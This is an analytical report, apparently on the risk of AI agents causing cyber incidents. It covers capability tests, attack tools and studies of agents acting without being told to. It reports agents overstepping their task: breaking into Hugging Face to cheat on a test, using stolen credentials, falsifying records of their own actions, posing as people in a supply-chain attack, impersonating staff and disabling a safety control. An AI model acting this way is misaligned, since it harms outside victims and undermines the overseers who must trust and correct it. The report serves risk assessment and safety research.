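METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most direct assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, meaning any set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust, and it expected robustness to increase substantially within months. METR's definition includes agents that never leave the developer's own machines,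 so a small rogue deployment need not have a victim abroad, or any victim outside the developer.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative" in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, because the two studies they found point in opposite directions. Both studies cover systems from mid-2025 or earlier. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that agents have since tried to copy themselves in controlled evaluations, but also that an agent acting alone faces barriers that a self-spreading program launched by a person does not.

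No self-sustaining rogue deployment is publicly known. The Hugging Face incident had some features of one, since agents used outside accounts and later agents built on the work of earlier ones. But METR describes the activity as winding down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR does not know why those runs ended, so the incident is poor evidence that anyone was in control.

### Rare failures over many runs

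A failure can be very rare in each run and still be likely overall. Let p be the chance that one run ends in an intrusion. The chance that it does not is 1 − p. If n runs are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one intrusion is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is one in a million, the results are as follows.

| Number of runs | Chance of at least one intrusion | Expected number of intrusions |
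|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

A developer who tests the model a thousand times will almost certainly see nothing wrong, then release it and have an intrusion within a few million runs. Smaller tests are even weaker evidence of safety. Wang and colleagues calculate that 15 sessions without harm are still compatible with a harm rate of about 20%.

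In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a partial remedy. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour and look at the highest of these probabilities. That maximum rises predictably with the number of queries, so they can forecast behaviour over up to a thousand times more queries than they tested.

The formula wrongly assumes that every run has the same p. The chance of an agent entering the restricted area of the imitation Medicare portal was above 90%, but in most runs an agent never meets a site that blocks any of its requests. An average of one in a million may mean that one task in a million leads an agent into a situation like the portal's. If so, developers would learn more by searching for those tasks than by repeating ordinary ones.

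Runs are not independent either. At Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another shared a message board, and more than half of them joined the attack. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a million runs always behave alike. If p is one in a million, the chance of any intrusion is also one in a million, far below the 63% the formula gives for independent runs, but any intrusion would involve all million agents. So for a given average p, runs that fail together make incidents larger, but rarer than the formula predicts.

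### Why multiplying the conditions can understate the risk

Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions gives the probability of the whole chain only if each figure is the chance that the condition holds given that the earlier ones do. People usually estimate each condition separately, and the result can be badly wrong when the same circumstances make several conditions likely at once.

Multiplying the average probabilities of inclination, reach and no timely stop can understate the chance that all three hold in the same run. In an invented example, one run in ten is a loosely controlled test, in which each condition independently has a 50% chance of holding. In the other nine, each has a 1% chance. Averaged over all runs, each condition holds 5.9% of the time, and multiplying the three averages gives about 1 in 4,900. But all three hold together in one in eight of the loosely controlled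 tests, which are a tenth of all runs, so the true figure is about 1 in 80, roughly 60 times higher.

Similarly, the missing safeguards in OpenAI's July tests affected what the agents were inclined to do as well as what they could do. That inclination also made them harder to stop. METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small successful falsifications. Dependence between the steps can also lower the risk. If a developer watches its most capable models most closely, multiplying averages will overstate the risk.

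### The case for concern

Jones and colleagues argue that a model can look safe in a small test and fail once it handles billions of requests. The best evidence against this is OpenAI's record. If one run in a million led to an intrusion, each billion runs OpenAI reviewed would have produced about a thousand intrusions, and it has disclosed far fewer. Either the average chance is much lower or the review missed most of the intrusions. I would not rely heavily on the first explanation, given how long the known cases took to surface.

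Training could make a model inclined to cause a cyber incident. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, developers reward models for pursuing the problems they are given very aggressively and, in effect, for convincing people that they have solved them. This could encourage models to cheat on tests, although Uuk and colleagues find only weak evidence that such cheating emerges under natural conditions. Cheating on a test can lead to attacking a stranger, even though the two seem very different. The attack on Hugging Face grew directly out of attempts to cheat on a test.

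The remaining argument concerns geography. Mittelsteadt and colleagues, writing about directed attacks, warn that agents could pursue thousands of targets at once and that defences organised by country may not cope. The same applies to undirected incidents, since an agent that roams the web will encounter many foreign systems. However, an intrusion is harder to handle when the victim is abroad, but no more likely, and several of the known targets were American.

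### The case against

In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, written for the security firm Kudelski Security, Hamiel (2026) urged security professionals to keep that case in perspective. His point has some merit, since the most serious known intrusion came from a hacking test with safeguards off, which is not how customers use these models. The Medicare case weakens his point, because that agent was only doing web research, though without the full safeguards of a public product. Developers will also keep running tests with safeguards off, because they need to know what their models can do.

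A second objection is that developers can switch off the computers their agents run on. This is a strong reason to doubt the worst versions of the rogue scenario, and METR's finding that early-2026 agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust supports it. The objection is much weaker for short intrusions. OpenAI could have stopped the Medicare agent at any moment, but did not know it needed to. The objection also fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, calls the questions these models raise "thorny" and expects more incidents even without open-weight models.

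Finally, human attackers still cause most of the harm, as the thefts from Medibank and MediSecure illustrate. Uuk and colleagues take a similar view, advising regulators not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence behind them. They also warn against dismissing loss of control, but their review covers only systems that seek power and resist correction, which excludes an agent that breaks into a statistics portal to complete an assigned task. A government with one budget for human attacks and AI incidents should probably still spend most of it on human attacks, but deterring human attackers does nothing to prevent incidents that no one directed.

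## Testing whether the system is able to attack

Ability is the easiest of the six conditions to test. A tester tells the model to attack a practice target and sees whether it gets in. Judging what a success means for a real hospital or ministry is much harder, and the answer depends heavily on the kind of test.

### Puzzles and known flaws

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag puzzle. The model has to find a weakness in a small program or website and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its puzzles from beginner to expert. No model could complete the expert ones before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

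A model that solves such a puzzle has one skill, such as finding a flaw in a web page. The puzzle leaves out most of an intrusion, including choosing which machine to look at and getting from there to the next one. It also always has a solution, while a real system may have no way in.

Other tests give the model a known flaw. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study of an open-weight model, used one called ExploitBench. In that test, the model has to build a complete exploit, meaning a working attack that uses the flaw. A pass doesn't show whether the model could have found the flaw itself, or whether any real target still has it.

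OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench. The model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen fixes and write-ups for the older ones in training, since older flaws tend to have them. Either way, the 39.0% score is a better indication of what the model could do in the weeks after a flaw becomes public, when many owners have not yet repaired it.

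### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a practice network of several machines on which the model has to carry out a whole intrusion. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a small company's network. The model starts with access to it and has to complete 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the entire network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps of one AISI cyber range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later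 version of the same model completed both ranges.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The test ranges had no active defenders and few of the usual defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a range with separate corporate, management and research areas, a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and automated security software on the machines. AISI had not planted a route for the model to find. The agents' instructions contained only their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research area's Windows systems.

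Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the Zero Energy range. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two had. The run counts below for that range come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

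| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

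Small differences in this table could be due to chance. With ten attempts, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and 6 successes with a rate of about 26% to 88%. So the scores on The Last Ones do not prove that the later version of Mythos Preview was better at it. But the jump from no successes to 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy is far too large to be chance.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The "five hours" in many headlines refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

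Zero Energy was easier than a real intrusion in several ways. No security team was watching. The testers had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest updates. An error in the network's setup also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, though without any login. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the models could get in from the open internet.

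Other features of the tests probably held the models back. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had tightened internet access in its tests after its own agents acted beyond their task in the summer. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. It also thinks better scaffolding, bigger budgets or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to read the findings "as a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right for the models' skill, but not for their chance of success on a network with people watching it, which could well be lower.

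All 23 successful runs also attacked the same network. They show that the models are reliable there (12 out of 12 implies a true success rate above roughly 78%), but not what share of real networks the models could compromise. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He bases this on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that Zero Energy may be better protected than many live networks.

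### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI also tracks the length of cyber task that a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It records or estimates this time for each task in a set of self-contained exercises, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

If this length doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. In November 2025, AISI estimated d at 8 months, so the length would grow by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026, it revised d to 4.7 months, which raises the yearly factor to about 5.9. A model that started at 16 minutes would reach 45 minutes after a year on the old estimate and 94 minutes on the new one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI said in its post on the doubling times that it could not yet tell whether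 they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

The estimate of 4.7 months is fairly stable: leaving out any one model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculates a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's tests on software tasks. However, the exercises no longer work as a measure at the top of the range. Only six take a human eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

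AISI also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) so it can compare old and new models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. The trend is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast models are improving, but a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker, or a developer's own test, can get a model to do today.

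Scores therefore go out of date within months. Haigh advises organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier. He also cites AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the best models by four to six months, and expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

### Whether a model could copy itself

A self-sustaining rogue deployment needs abilities besides intrusion. RepliBench, AISI's 2025 test suite, divides self-replication into obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's files out, starting the copy on another machine and keeping it running. The best models at the time managed many of these tasks separately but struggled with cloud companies' identity checks and with keeping copies running for long. AISI judged that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication.

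Those models are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence that current models would fail. Their successes are also limited evidence, because passing the stages one at a time in simplified conditions does not show that a model could complete them in sequence while a cloud company was trying to shut it down. Zero Energy doesn't fill this gap, because it tested whether models could take over a network, not whether they could keep running on it.

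### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI sorts its models' cyber abilities into levels under its Preparedness Framework, its own policy on dangerous capabilities. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier models High. A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

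In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. In September it designated Astra as Critical, the first time it had used that designation. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra had by then found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems without help.

The outside evidence is more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on individual tasks in simulated network attacks, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, where Sol scored 85%. But it also reports that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

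This apparent contradiction of the Critical label may only be a disagreement about the word "hardened", which has no agreed meaning. AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, although Zero Energy had no security team. The label is best read as OpenAI's judgement, under its own standard, that Astra needs the company's strictest safeguards. It is not a measurement that outsiders could repeat, and it concerns what Astra can do rather than what it is inclined to do.

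Irregular's scores also depend heavily on the difficulty of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's 94% makes it look almost equal to Astra, but it never succeeded on Zero Energy. The two models scored about the same on evading detection, with 52% for Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Attacks on real victims

Real attacks happen outside the artificial conditions of a cyber range, but they are a biased sample, because attackers choose their victims and the public hears mostly about successful attempts.

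The best-known case is a 2025 espionage campaign in which Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, according to the account Anthropic published that November. Mittelsteadt and colleagues list the targets as technology and financial companies, government bodies and critical infrastructure. Anthropic said only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated its results, for instance by claiming to have found credentials that did not work. Several security researchers doubted the account, partly because Anthropic had published no technical traces that others could check. The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to interpret, because people made the main decisions.

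Mittelsteadt and colleagues think such false claims are becoming less of a problem. They point to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers received a great many AI-written reports of imaginary bugs in 2025, but now receive more confirmed vulnerabilities than they did before AI. This may be too optimistic. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online after fixes for two flaws in the PHP programming language were released on 21 October 2026.

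The same article covers a November 2026 Google report on exploit_agent, a system Google found on a server its operator had left exposed. The system monitors patches to popular web applications, works out which flaw each patch fixes, and attacks sites with an exploit it writes itself. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws without a human involved. Comments in one file were in Russian, which is weak evidence of who the operator was. The victims' data suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

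The server also held stolen data, so the operator had broken into something. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google does not give the number of victims or establish that the system's own exploits led to the theft. Software makers had also already fixed the flaws. The case is good evidence that an AI system can attack websites in another country without a person directing it at the time, but only websites that are slow to install updates. It provides no evidence about well-maintained ones.

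ARTEX is the most widespread of these tools. A developer released it for free in summer 2026 for penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its own systems and report the weaknesses. The FBI's 13 November alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), explains that a user types a goal in ordinary language and AI agents carry out the steps. ARTEX has no model of its own. It works with Claude and GPT models, but attackers mostly use cheap Chinese ones, above all DeepSeek's Flash family.

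According to the FBI, criminals and other attackers have used ARTEX against organisations around the world since at least August. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation. Attacks on South Korean financial companies exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that the developer denied responsibility for such crimes. The developer took the original down in October, but copies still circulate. In early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet.

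Some claims about ARTEX are uncertain. The FBI alert says that a compromise of customers of ConnectWise, a backup service, "enabled access" to more than 2,250 further customer accounts. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes the same event as attempted sign-ins, which would put most of those accounts at level 1 of the severity scale instead of level 2. Stanton's *What is ARTEX?* (2026) found no evidence connecting the tool to the large American outages of mid-November. Press reports also link it to breaches of American government agencies, but the FBI alert does not, according to Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems*.

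ARTEX matters to this assessment because its users do not need Astra. With suitable scaffolding, a cheap model can break into real organisations, particularly through supplier portals and old, unmaintained services. The Medicare statistics portal was one such system.

### Where the assessment goes wrong

The lack of defenders is probably the largest difference between a range and a real network. Help Net Security quotes Google's view that current attack tools "trade stealth for velocity", which is consistent with Irregular's flat scores on evasion. In one ARTEX intrusion, security software blocked the attempts to reach the network's central servers. But alarms help only if somebody acts on them in time, and an organisation whose security staff work office hours may not respond within three hours.

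A test without safeguards overstates the danger from an attacker who buys access to Astra, since the public version should refuse most of the requests. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to get round its restrictions. The same result may be about right for a test or training run that spills into outside systems, since the agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases also lacked full safeguards. An assessor who discounts every score from an unsafeguarded model will therefore underestimate the danger in this second scenario.

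Cheating can raise a score without any gain in the ability being tested. In OpenAI's July evaluation, a made-up solution would presumably have passed, because apparently nothing checked how the agents had found their answers. Testers have to read the records of the runs to notice cheating. A model may still be dangerous even if its score is thrown out. The agents in OpenAI's evaluation cheated by breaking into a real company, which is much stronger evidence of ability than success on any practice task.

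Finally, developers often grade their own models. A high score helps a company sell its model, although a Critical rating also brings costs and restrictions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the accusation that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, with sceptics noting that GPT-5.5 did equally well on various cyber tests. Results from AISI's ranges partly support both sides, since Mythos Preview could do roughly what Anthropic claimed and GPT-5.5 matched its April score on The Last Ones. Irregular is less independent than AISI because developers use it as a contractor, but AISI also needs their cooperation to test models before launch.

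### Reading a score

A pass is evidence that the model can break into networks no better defended than the one in the test, from the same starting position and with the same safeguard settings. Each protection a real network has that the test lacked makes success less likely, usually by an amount nobody has measured. An assessor should list the differences between the test and the real network before using the result. For Zero Energy, the list would begin with the test's lack of a security team and the model's head start inside the network.

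Failing a test should count for much less than passing one. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but in July an agent running on it had already executed code on one of Hugging Face's live machines. An assessor can already assume that an AI system is able to attack neglected targets like the Medicare portal.

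## Testing whether it would attack without being told to

In a capability test, evaluators tell the system to attack, so the test cannot show what it would do without that instruction. A more capable system can also be less inclined to misbehave. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges in its suite of real-world software, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%. But in a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra received fewer than half as many serious flags for misaligned behaviour as Sol.

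Testers measure an agent's propensity to attack without being told to in three ways. After an incident, they read transcripts of the agent's reasoning and actions, which may suggest why it acted as it did but only cover a case that has already gone wrong. They also count out-of-scope actions over many runs, which gives a rate only for the tasks tested. The third way is to give the agent an impossible task and watch what it tries. This brings out the behaviour quickly, so it probably exaggerates how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary work.

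### What the agents at Hugging Face wanted

Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board that the roughly 1,200 agents shared.

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer. In the first weeks, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had described the goal as stealing the answers to the test. METR bases its conclusion partly on 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It had an AI model label their reasons, allowing several for each agent. The model labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR did not have time to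 check the labels carefully, so the numbers are rough. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful.

The agents knew that they were exceeding their task. METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for this and found no agent that had concluded the hacking was intended. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Knowing this rarely changed what an agent did. One that carried on explained, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. One agent refused to take part.

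In the whole set of transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some regarded reporting as outside their task, and others saw nobody to report to. A few instead raised concerns on the message board, where most readers were agents doing the same thing.

Some 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board (58%) joined the attack, but that share does not measure their propensity to attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined. Whether an agent joined therefore depended heavily on its situation, which an average again hides.

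### What the investigators could not establish

The seven questions METR and OpenAI agreed on did not cover three things an assessor of propensity would want to know: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

METR also had no access to the internal research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, so it could not rerun the model under different conditions. OpenAI, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report, removed some details of how it had trained and used that model.

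The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents. METR noticed that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but disclosed in its report that it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for this analysis.

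Even an accurate transcript may not show why an agent acted, because a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced the model. OpenAI says in its safety overview for Astra that auditors need methods besides examining this reasoning.

According to The Decoder, METR's report on the first months of 2026 had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments, and others invented results or tried to cover their tracks. These cases are some evidence of a wider pattern, which makes it hard to treat the Hugging Face incident as a freak event. But we can't calculate a rate without knowing the total number of runs, and an agent can invent a result without harming any outsider.

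### Counting out-of-scope actions

AISI's count of unsanctioned actions comes from a known number of runs, although AISI was not trying to measure propensity. In July 2026, it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. The developers' cyber filters were off, and the agents had internet access so that they could download tools. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine. AISI stopped the runs within an hour and later found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8%).

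In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people will install. It posed as several invented people to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept its code. When somebody challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

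The average of 8% hides large differences between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the runs were independent, the result for Mythos 5 would be consistent with a true rate of about 10% to 36%. The real uncertainty is greater, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The other models' 44 clean runs are weak evidence that those models are safe, since there were only about nine per model.

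It is also uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes. The agent seems to have mistaken the open-source project for part of the exercise. That would make the attack less alarming as a sign of the model's intentions, but just as dangerous to the maintainer.

AISI later tested a pre-release version of Astra on a fully simulated internet, again with the cyber filters off. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026), Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gooding describes the targets as simulated open-source maintainers.

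### Why the rates cannot be compared

The 8% from July and the 29.2% from September measure different things, so they don't show that the problem more than tripled. The July figure covers seven models and counts any unsanctioned action on the live internet, whether or not it succeeded, while the later figures each cover one model and count only completed supply-chain attacks. Real maintainers turned the July agent away, but the later tests used simulated maintainers, who may be easier or harder to fool. AISI also misconfigured the prompt in some of the July runs, which led the agent to treat a solvable task as impossible within the rules.

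Four different counts cover GPT-5.6 Sol, and they show how much the method matters. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports AISI's general count of cheating on its cyber tests, and Gooding gives the figures for OpenAI's simulation.

| Test | What it counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tests, reported in July | Attempts at any out-of-scope or forbidden action | 12.6% of runs | – |
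| AISI's runs of late July | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 2.9% of runs | – |
| AISI's simulation | Completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| OpenAI's simulation of about 54,000 coding tasks | Serious flags | 73 flags (0.13 per 100 tasks) | 34 flags (0.06 per 100 tasks) |

The highest and lowest figures for Sol differ by a factor of nearly a hundred.

The models also rank in opposite orders in the last two rows. OpenAI uses its simulation to argue that Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, but in AISI's simulation Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. Both results could be correct, because a hacking test gives an agent a reason to attack, which ordinary coding tasks seldom do. Astra is also much more capable, so it would complete more attacks than Sol even if it attempted no more. To isolate propensity,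 testers would have to publish the share of runs in which each model attempted an attack as well as the share in which it completed one.

OpenAI's result is reassuring about everyday coding, except that Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one of the serious cases, Astra extracted a credential and used it to read private messages. The Hugging Face and Victorian incidents also involved credentials that agents had found.

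Another weakness of simulations is that the agent may recognise them. It may then attack more freely, or it may behave better because it infers that someone may be grading it. Nobody can correct for this without knowing which effect is larger. Anthropic describes its own simulated cases of misbehaviour as early warning signs rather than real-world incidents, and that description seems about right for AISI's 29.2% figure too.

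### An impossible task and an order never to stop

In October 2026, the AI safety company Trajectory Labs tested how agents respond to an impossible task. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its built-in safeguards on. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* explains that they had to find the official answers to ten problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics test maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. These problems did not exist. The instructions repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up, but did not tell them to hack anything.

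On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and private test records. Epoch AI noticed and set up a decoy, along with a channel where the agents could write to its staff. AndreyEx, a Russian technology site, reports that in three hours the agents sent 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages to the staff. In some messages they posed as Epoch AI employees, or as engineers and auditors who needed the data. They also tried more than 200 times to reach the test records.

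Trajectory Labs found out by reading the transcripts, told Epoch AI the next morning, and moved the experiment to a copy of the site. On 23 October some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real one, and further restrictions did not keep all of them away. From 26 October, Epoch AI agreed to more tests on its live site. Later, in test environments with no internet connection, agents disabled a fake safety control in all three completed runs. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*

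The incident is evidence that current agents will attack a stranger's website when nobody has asked them to hack, even with the model's standard safeguards on. It is weaker evidence of how often they would do so, because few customers ask for something that does not exist and then forbid the agent to stop. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Epoch AI did not independently verify which models took part, so Trajectory Labs is the only source for Gemini's involvement. Trajectory Labs has admitted faults in its procedure, and Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* lists the lack of Epoch AI's permission among them.

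Perhaps the most useful observation is that some agents, able to write directly to Epoch AI's staff, used the channel to deceive them. At Hugging Face, some agents had cited having no one to tell as a reason for not reporting. So giving agents a way to contact a person may not be enough, at least when their instructions treat giving up as failure.

### Misalignment, persistence or bad instructions

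All these agents were misaligned in the broad sense, so the disagreement is over the cause. They may have acquired aims beyond their tasks, which would be misalignment in a stronger sense. Alternatively, training may have made them too persistent, or people may have set their tasks badly.

The best evidence for aims beyond the task comes from Hugging Face, where some agents gave up their own chance of success to get information for the others. However, a researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases, which could explain this behavior. METR also found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but only rarely, and weakly, about hiding from people. The Mythos 5 agent did deceive people, but it did so to complete its task. Hidden aims remain possible, but the behavior in these cases can be explained without them.

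Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute emphasizes human decisions. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. There is considerable evidence for her view. METR reports an estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets in OpenAI's July test were impossible to attack in the required way. OpenAI says that AISI's prompt named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the prompt in Anthropic's tests stated that there was no internet access, so Claude took the real systems it found to be part of the exercise.

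Bad instructions don't explain everything, though. Nobody asked the Medicare agent or the Trajectory Labs agents to hack. AISI reports that in some July runs the agent overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* reports that in May 2026 a Gemini model entered three companies' systems because of the same fault at Irregular that affected Anthropic and Meta. Google says the model stopped each time once it recognised that the systems were real. If Google's account is right, a model that enters real systems because of its testers' error can still stop there, which the agents at Hugging Face did not do.

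Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the behaviour is hard to remove, because it appears at several developers that have strong commercial reasons to remove it. Persistence learned in training best explains this pattern, since developers train their models in similar ways and reward them for finishing tasks. OpenAI described its July research model as highly persistent, and AISI lists persistent pursuit of the goal first among the causes of its incident. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the researchers who investigated Hugging Face also doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents.

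The most likely explanation combines two of these causes. Training makes the models reluctant to give up, and badly designed tasks determine where that reluctance does damage. The difference matters to an assessor because a developer can fix a faulty test in a day, but the model will still tend to persist in every customer's work, including on tasks that are just as badly designed.

### Results that would separate the explanations

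The explanations predict different results if testers change one thing at a time.

| Change | Bad instructions | Persistence from training | Aims beyond the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the task solvable and state its limits clearly | Attacks almost stop | Attacks become rarer but continue on hard tasks | Attacks continue where they serve the other aim |
| Keep the task impossible, but accept "this cannot be done" as a correct answer | Attacks continue if the limits are still unclear | Attacks fall sharply | Little change |
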